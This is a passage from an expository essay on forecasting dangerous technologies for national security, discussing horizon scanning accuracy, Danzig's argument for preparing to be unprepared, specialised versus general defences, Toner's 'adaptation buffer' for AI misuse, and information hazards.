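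The most detailed American plan for a scanning system came from a committee of the US National Academies, working for the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's research office. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommended a system that never stops collecting evidence and revising its forecasts, because a one-off study cannot include signs that appear after its publication. Its operators would:

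1. define the users' goals and the resources available;
2. choose forecasting methods and gather information from experts and the public;
3. rank technologies by their likely impact and how soon they might arrive;
4. set thresholds for the signs they are tracking and watch for anything unusual;
5. help officials change their spending as the probabilities change;
6. keep the old forecasts, so that people can check how accurate they were.

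Some of the most important work is secret, so the National Research Council committee suggested watching proxies such as patent filings, research grants, venture capital and talk at industry conferences. It admits that patents are a poor guide on their own. It estimates that companies use fewer than 2% of the patents they file, and a technology can spread widely before its patent is granted.

Adding more sources does not solve this, because it also adds coincidences. A collection of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs. If just one unrelated pair in a million looks connected, scanners will have 500,000 false leads. According to *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, scanners in that field call false leads "noise" and missed relevant items "silence". Searching more widely usually reduces silence but increases noise.

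The committee's second report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), proposed that analysts start by imagining a damaging event instead of listing technologies, work backwards to what would have to happen first, and then watch for those steps. This could catch what the committee called "gearing down", in which people solve a problem with older or simpler technology, as Iraq did with its calutrons.

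The committee's example of a missed sign came from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Intelligence analysts and the novelist Tom Clancy had both imagined airliners as weapons, but no forecasting system was tracking signs such as flying students who wanted to learn to take off but not to land. Analysts would also need to know how many harmless students behaved oddly to judge whether this sign, which looks obvious now, would have helped. This is the same kind of figure needed for plutonium in the tube example.

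### How accurate scanning has been

There is little evidence on how accurate these forecasts are, and hardly any of it concerns dangerous routes. The National Academies committee was supposed to evaluate forecasts from a new online system called Signtific, but it found the output "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The data were too sparse, and Signtific had not recorded which region or culture each contribution came from. The committee still thought a better system was feasible. It wanted to judge such a system by whether it gave people useful insights and led them to prevent bad surprises, rather than by how many predictions came true. That standard is reasonable for a tool meant to widen people's imagination, but it makes failure hard to detect.

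Medicine has better data. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared the predictions of Britain's main early warning system for health technologies with experts' opinions of the technologies' impact three to five years later. The system had flagged 71% of the technologies that the experts judged important and 27% of those they did not. Only 14% of the technologies it flagged were judged important.

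These figures imply that only about 6 in every 100 technologies mattered, which explains how they can all be true. The system would have flagged about four of those six, along with 25 of the other 94. A warning therefore raised the chance that a technology would matter from 6% to 14%, and the absence of a warning lowered it to about 2%. That is useful, but even a flagged technology was unlikely to matter. The 71% is also uncertain, with a 95% range from 36% to 92%. And the warnings may have changed the outcome, because health services use them to control which technologies spread.

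A later Spanish study used an easier test. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, report that scanners identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. Of those from the three main sources, 31% received a full official assessment three years after being identified. But an assessment shows only that officials thought a technology was worth studying. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* adds that the field has no standard way of reporting how scanners find, select and rank technologies, which makes programmes hard to compare.

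Military forecasts seem to have been much more accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

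By contrast, Kott and Perconti report that *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead were successful, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter-term forecasts. Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted date, so a forecast for 20 years ahead counted as right only if the event happened 14 to 26 years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti gave full credit to anything that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived ten years early, although early arrivals are what defenders most need to know about.

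Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they did not count technologies that appeared without being forecast. They acknowledge that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one wrongly. Their result is good evidence that specialists can tell which military technologies are feasible, but it is no evidence that a list of routes will be complete.

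### Danzig's case for planning to be wrong

Danzig, a former navy secretary who studied Aum Shinrikyo, argues that long-term predictions about national security will usually fail, however much the methods improve. He thinks governments should keep predicting but also "prepare to be unprepared".

Danzig bases part of his case on past failures of prediction. American planners in 1990 did not foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, the attacks of 2001 or the long wars that followed. He also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics and found few signs that their expertise made them better forecasters than simple rules or well-read amateurs. Danzig adds that people remember Winston Churchill's correct warnings about Germany and forget his failed predictions, so prediction looks easier than it is.

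He also describes how planners can build a mistaken forecast into their equipment. From the 1960s the Pentagon tested most of its investments against one scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Officials reasoned that forces able to handle such a demanding war could handle any smaller one. But American armoured vehicles designed for that war proved vulnerable to roadside bombs in Iraq, which shows that a defence against the worst route does not necessarily work against an easier one.

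Danzig recommends five changes:

- make decisions faster, and postpone some of them until more is known;
- build factories that can switch quickly to new products;
- choose equipment that people can adapt to other uses;
- buy more equipment for short-term use, and replace it more often;
- support several competing designs, even if that looks inefficient.

His evidence is mostly about politics and war, which are harder to predict than whether a machine will work. Kott and Perconti's results suggest that he is too pessimistic about technology. But a route forecast depends on both the technology and the politics, because somebody has to choose the route and pay for it. The following example shows that his advice is also useful to forecasters who are right more often than he expects.

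### A specialised defence or a general one?

Suppose an attack could come by route A, route B or something else, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Defenders can build only one of three defences. A specialised defence prevents 90% of the damage from one route and none from the others, while a general defence prevents 50% of the damage from any route. A sign like the order for tubes changes the probabilities to 29%, 59% and 12%, and the last column uses these.

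| Defence | Damage prevented if A | If B | If anything else | Expected at first | Expected after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised against A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 26% |
| Specialised against B | 0% | 90% | 0% | 27% | 53% |
| General | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With A at 60%, the defence against A is slightly better than the general one, but only if A's true probability is above 56%. Forecasts are rarely accurate to within four percentage points. People also tend to give "anything else" too low a probability, so the 60% for A is probably too high. The general defence is the safer choice here unless the forecaster has unusually good evidence for A.

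Waiting for the sign would be better still if it were safe. There is a 41% chance that the sign will appear, in which case the defenders can choose the defence against B. Otherwise, A's probability rises to 81% and they can choose the defence against A with more confidence. Waiting prevents 65% of the damage on average, compared with 54% for committing to A at once. An attack during the wait would cancel the benefit, so defenders who can build quickly have the most to gain from waiting. This is why Danzig's advice to speed up production complements his advice to postpone decisions.

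General defences protect against more than one route. The ability to replace an encryption algorithm quickly helps against any attack on that algorithm. Protective masks work against viruses that nobody has identified. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn how a network normally behaves and respond to anything unusual. These systems could catch some new methods of attack, but an intruder who behaves like an ordinary employee could get past them. Reducing an actor's motive is the most general defence because it works against every route, and Kemp's argument about nuclear weapons relies largely on this approach.

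### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have before a capability spreads. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner argues that governments may be able to control who builds the most advanced AI models, because that takes huge numbers of specialised chips. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so controls on it have to cover more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Real nuclear controls have been easier to enforce because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks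 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out, enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing freely downloadable models, so that the buffer ends later. Better forecasts and tests can also reveal a dangerous capability sooner, so that it starts earlier. During the buffer, governments could help power and water companies improve their computer security, plan how to recover from large attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as a complement to restricting AI models' capabilities.

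Toner's approach is realistic about copying, but some of these measures take far longer than the buffer may last. If a downloadable model catches up in six months, companies can install urgent software fixes in time, but nobody can develop a universal flu vaccine, so slow measures have to begin before the capability appears. Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

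It can also be hard to tell when a buffer has begun. Toner thought one had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because developers' tests suggested their models were close to giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 then found no clear benefit for novices. It would still have been sensible to start early on measures such as disease monitoring, which are useful anyway.

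### Getting the protection first

Governments can also try to make protective technologies arrive before harmful ones, by speeding up the former or slowing down the latter. This is called differential technology development. The Institute for Progress's *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), a comment to the American military research agency DARPA, recommends using forecasts to decide which projects to fund and in what order.

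Suppose a dangerous capability has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and a protective technology will take eight years to develop. The chance that the capability arrives first is 55%. If extra money shortens the work to five years, the chance falls to 39%. The funder does not need to know which route will lead to the capability, as long as the protection works against all of them.

Protective work is hard to tell from harmful work because the same research can serve both purposes. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both attackers and defenders. Developers can sometimes control who gets access first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. They can also build in limits. The Institute for Progress credits DARPA with restricting the speed and altitude at which commercial satellite-navigation receivers would work. The institute also warns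 that managers may play down the risks of projects they are promoting, so someone else should make or check the forecasts.

### Costs, false alarms and leaks

A general defence often costs more than a defence against one route, but building a separate defence for each listed route is also expensive and still leaves unlisted routes open. Cost comparisons can also omit the cost of a wrong forecast. For example, a specialised system that costs $200 million and should last 20 years works out at $10 million a year, while a simpler one that costs $75 million and lasts five years works out at $15 million. But if the threat changes after five years, the specialised system will have cost $40 million for each useful year.

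General measures may also have everyday benefits, as protective equipment does in a natural epidemic. But they are not always the right choice. If the general defence in the earlier example prevented only 30% of the damage, the defence against A would be better whenever A's probability was above a third.

**Officials may start to ignore warnings if most are false alarms.** In the British medical figures, about six warnings in seven were wrong. Raising the threshold for a warning would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more of the important cases. It is better to match the response to the probability. If checking a warning costs $1 million and acting on a true one saves $20 million, a check can be worthwhile at any probability above 5%. A second, independent check as reliable as the first would raise the probability that a warning is right from 14% to about 30% if it confirmed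 the warning, and lower it to about 6% if it didn't. Officials can save expensive measures for warnings that pass the second check. Attaching the probability to each warning also helps.

**Published lists of dangerous routes can inform attackers.** This kind of risk, which comes from spreading true information, is called an information hazard. The National Academies committee recognised that its open website might host public discussions of how to disrupt the United States. It proposed two teams, one to run the open system and another to handle sensitive scenarios privately.

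Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to spot a missing route or challenge a bad reason for dismissing one. Gsponer, for example, stopped naming Iraq in public at a time when few others were looking for calutrons. Forecasters can often publish what defenders need without publishing the method, as happened in the response to the encryption weaknesses of December 2026.

Naming old, well-documented routes gives attackers little they could not find in a library. A ranking of the easiest routes, or a list of unmonitored ones, would help them much more. The list of indicators also needs protection, because a government that knows customs officers are looking for tubes can try to make the tubes domestically.
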